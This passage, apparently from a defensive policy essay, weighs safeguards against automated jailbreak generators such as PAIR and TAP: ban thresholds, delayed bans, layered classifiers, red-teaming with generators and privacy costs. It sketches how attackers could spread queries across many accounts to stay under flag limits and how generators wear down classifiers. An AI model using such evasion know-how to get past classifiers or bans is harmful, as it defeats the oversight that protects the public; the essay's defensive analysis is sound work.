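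A developer can ban accounts for repeated flags without banning many innocent people, provided false flags occur at random. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Someone who sends 1,000 ordinary messages in 30 days would get 0.5 false flags on average, and the chance of getting ten is less than one in a billion. If the classifier flagged every failure, a generator that fails 29 times per answer would reach ten flags before its first answer. An attacker who stayed below ten flags in any 30 days would need more than ten years to get 40 answers with one account, but could get them in 30 days with 129 accounts.

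But false flags are concentrated among users whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If a toxicologist's normal work sets off the classifier 2% of the time, 1,000 messages would produce about 20 flags, and a limit of ten would lock the toxicologist out. OpenAI's special access programme for life-science work is a sensible complement to strict limits because it takes these users out of the group the limits apply to.

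Identity checks make it more expensive to return after a ban. Anthropic began introducing them for a few uses in 2026, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the company's help page. Identity checks do little against someone whose prompt never triggers a safeguard, which is why bans have a low priority in the middle column of the table. An attacker who uses a generator has to pay any increase in the price of an account again after each ban.

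Developers can also delay the ban, an idea from the image research. Chen and colleagues noticed that an attacker who loses an account immediately learns which query triggered the ban. If the developer closes accounts only at set query counts, each 10% higher than the last, the attacker learns less and gains at most 10% more queries per account. In their example, the best attack would still need about 88 accounts instead of 97. A developer guarding dangerous chemistry information can't safely delay for long, because one of those extra queries could get the attacker the answer. It could instead stop answering at once and close the account later.

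#### Better classifiers

Classifiers keep their high priority, for a slightly different reason. A classifier either recognises a shared prompt or lets through everyone who uses it, but against a generator even a classifier that sometimes fails makes each answer take more attempts, which produces more flags. Classifiers and bans therefore make each other more effective. In the earlier table, cutting the success rate from 10% of messages to 1% raises the expected number of bans over 40 answers from seven to 79.

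Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, shows how far classifiers have improved. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions by counting the high-risk vulnerabilities (at least six of eight questions answered) that human red-teamers found:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost relative to the first system | Ordinary traffic refused |
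|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest gain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation when it guards Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no better than the first, 198,000 queries would have revealed 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between some tests.

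The red-teamers were people looking for one strategy that got every question answered, so the table doesn't measure resistance to a program that starts afresh on each question. A rate per query is still the right kind of measure for a generator, because it counts failures as well as successes. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the probe, the component that needs the least compute, helps most when combined with the separate classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker model has to find a prompt that fools both.

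#### Testing with generators, and training on what they find

Vassilev advises developers to find and fix working prompts before attackers do. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, he also wants them to plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The article also quotes Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the software company 1Password, who wants every model update or change of instructions to automatically trigger a standard set of attacks.

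A test set of old prompts shows whether old patches still work. To test defences against a generator, a developer has to run the generator itself, with a strong attacker model that won't refuse to write attacks, because the generator can learn from the replies of each new version of the target model.

Testers usually run attacks on accounts that nobody will ban, as the UK AI Security Institute did. That is the right way to find out whether a classifier can fail, but it doesn't show whether a real attacker could avoid a ban for long enough to exploit the failure. Testers could help answer that by recording how many flags the generator raised for each answer. If an answer takes 50 flags and the developer closes accounts at ten, the attacker loses about five accounts per answer. If it takes three flags, enforcement won't stop this generator, and the developer needs a better classifier or a lower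 limit.

Developers can also train classifiers on the prompts that succeed in such tests. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response experiment showed how much a classifier can learn from imitations of a single jailbreak. A developer that has the generator doesn't have to wait for that first jailbreak to appear in its traffic. Cunningham and colleagues list automated red-teaming as a future source of training data, so their published results come from classifiers trained without it.

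Training on generated attacks ranks below running the tests because its benefits are narrower. A classifier that learns one generator's patterns may miss another's, and the attacker can change the generator's instructions. PAIR's prompts also often resemble legitimate questions from, for example, a novelist or a safety officer. A classifier trained on many of these prompts and few similar harmless requests may learn to refuse the legitimate questions too. Anthropic suggests creating harmless examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, so that the classifier learns where it lies.

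#### Blocking prompts and withholding code

Blocking the exact text of a jailbreak loses most of its value when a generator wrote that text for one request. Developers should still do it, because it takes almost no effort and works against both prompts that circulate on forums and the universal prompts that some automated methods produce. When someone reports a generated prompt, however, the developer gains more from finding the method behind it. The developer could search its logs for similar failed attempts from other accounts, or ask the reporter which program wrote the prompt.

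Withholding PAIR or TAP now would achieve nothing, since several companies include them in their testing products. If a new method beats production classifiers, withholding its code matters more than withholding a prompt would. A developer can quickly block a leaked prompt, but if a program leaks, it has to retrain its classifiers and perhaps change how it monitors accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's decision to withhold its code while telling both companies how the attack worked is a reasonable model, because it gives the companies time to build the other defences.

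### The case for keeping the old priorities

One of several reasonable objections to this reordering is that safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with little skill, who can't run sophisticated attacks. The UK AI Security Institute makes this point about its own result, noting that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets and less time. On this view, a developer that reorganises its defences around generators is focusing on the wrong attackers.

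For methods that take months to build, the objection holds, except that a skilled person could use one to find a universal prompt and give it to novices. The objection is weaker for PAIR and TAP because novices can now run them, but nobody has shown publicly that novices would get usable answers in a guarded domain. A developer can settle the question for its own model at modest cost by giving a few people without technical training a public generator, an open-weight attacker model and a budget, then counting the correct answers they get and the flags they trigger. If they get almost no correct answers, the developer has good reason to keep its current priorities.

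A second objection is that attackers will keep using low-effort prompts, so developers should concentrate on those. This is right where such prompts exist. Nobody needs a generator against a model like Grok 4.5, and its developer should deal with the prompts first. But FAR.AI's search found no universal prompt for the two best-defended models, so a program that writes a new prompt for each request is one of the attacker's remaining options there. The better a developer has already defended against low-effort prompts, the more the new priorities apply to it.

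Mistakenly prioritising these defences would also do fairly little harm, because most of them help against shared prompts as well. Batch-level monitoring can detect the same text arriving from 50 accounts, and a better classifier blocks both fixed and generated prompts. Testing with generators is the only defence specific to this threat, and it mainly takes computing time and staff.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Unlike judging a single exchange, monitoring across traffic requires the developer to keep what people wrote and compare it with what others wrote. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary puts users' privacy at risk. Identity checks add to the problem because, as Sun and colleagues observe, stronger identification reduces both access and privacy. The people it shuts out include those without the right documents and those with good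 reasons to stay anonymous.

Some technical measures reduce this exposure. Chen and colleagues' detector stores a short numerical code in place of each image, mainly to make it harder to fool and cheaper to run. A monitor for text could do the same, though the code may still reveal a good deal about the text. Brown and colleagues' monitor compares each request with summaries of groups and keeps the full text of suspicious requests, which a language model has to read to reach a decision. A developer could also keep long-term storage to the few domains where misuse could kill many people, and ask for identification only from users who want access to those capabilities. These measures would not satisfy someone who objects to any retention, and Anthropic has already lost some goodwill over its 30-day retention policy.

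Finally, stricter defences refuse more harmless requests and ban more innocent users, though the evidence for classifiers is more encouraging. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original classifier system and 0.05% for its latest, which red-teamers found no easier to break. But the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flagged more harmless coding requests than the one it replaced, so a quick response to a specific attack can still increase false positives.

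The objection is strong for monitoring across accounts. In its best result with 100 ordinary conversations per attack conversation, Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of ordinary conversations. If the same rates applied to accounts, and one account in 100,000 belonged to an attacker, the monitor would flag about 1,470 innocent accounts for every 100,000 and catch the attacker about two times in three. That is roughly 2,200 innocent accounts flagged for every attacker caught, so no developer could ban people on that basis.

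A developer can use such a monitor to choose which accounts to review, and ban an account only when several signals indicate abuse, such as repeated classifier flags, many rewordings of one dangerous request and links to accounts the developer has already closed. Requiring each additional signal rules out most of the remaining innocent accounts if innocent users rarely show these signals together. The number of failed attempts at a single dangerous request should be among the most useful signals, because a generator can hardly avoid failed attempts and few innocent users would make many.

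Published enforcement figures can't show how often developers ban people by mistake. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for violations of every kind. About 52,000 of the banned users appealed, and the company overturned 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans, but these rates leave out innocent people who didn't appeal, such as those who opened an account with a competitor instead. A developer that starts banning people for failed jailbreak attempts could measure its errors more directly by having staff review a random sample of the bans, including those that nobody appealed.
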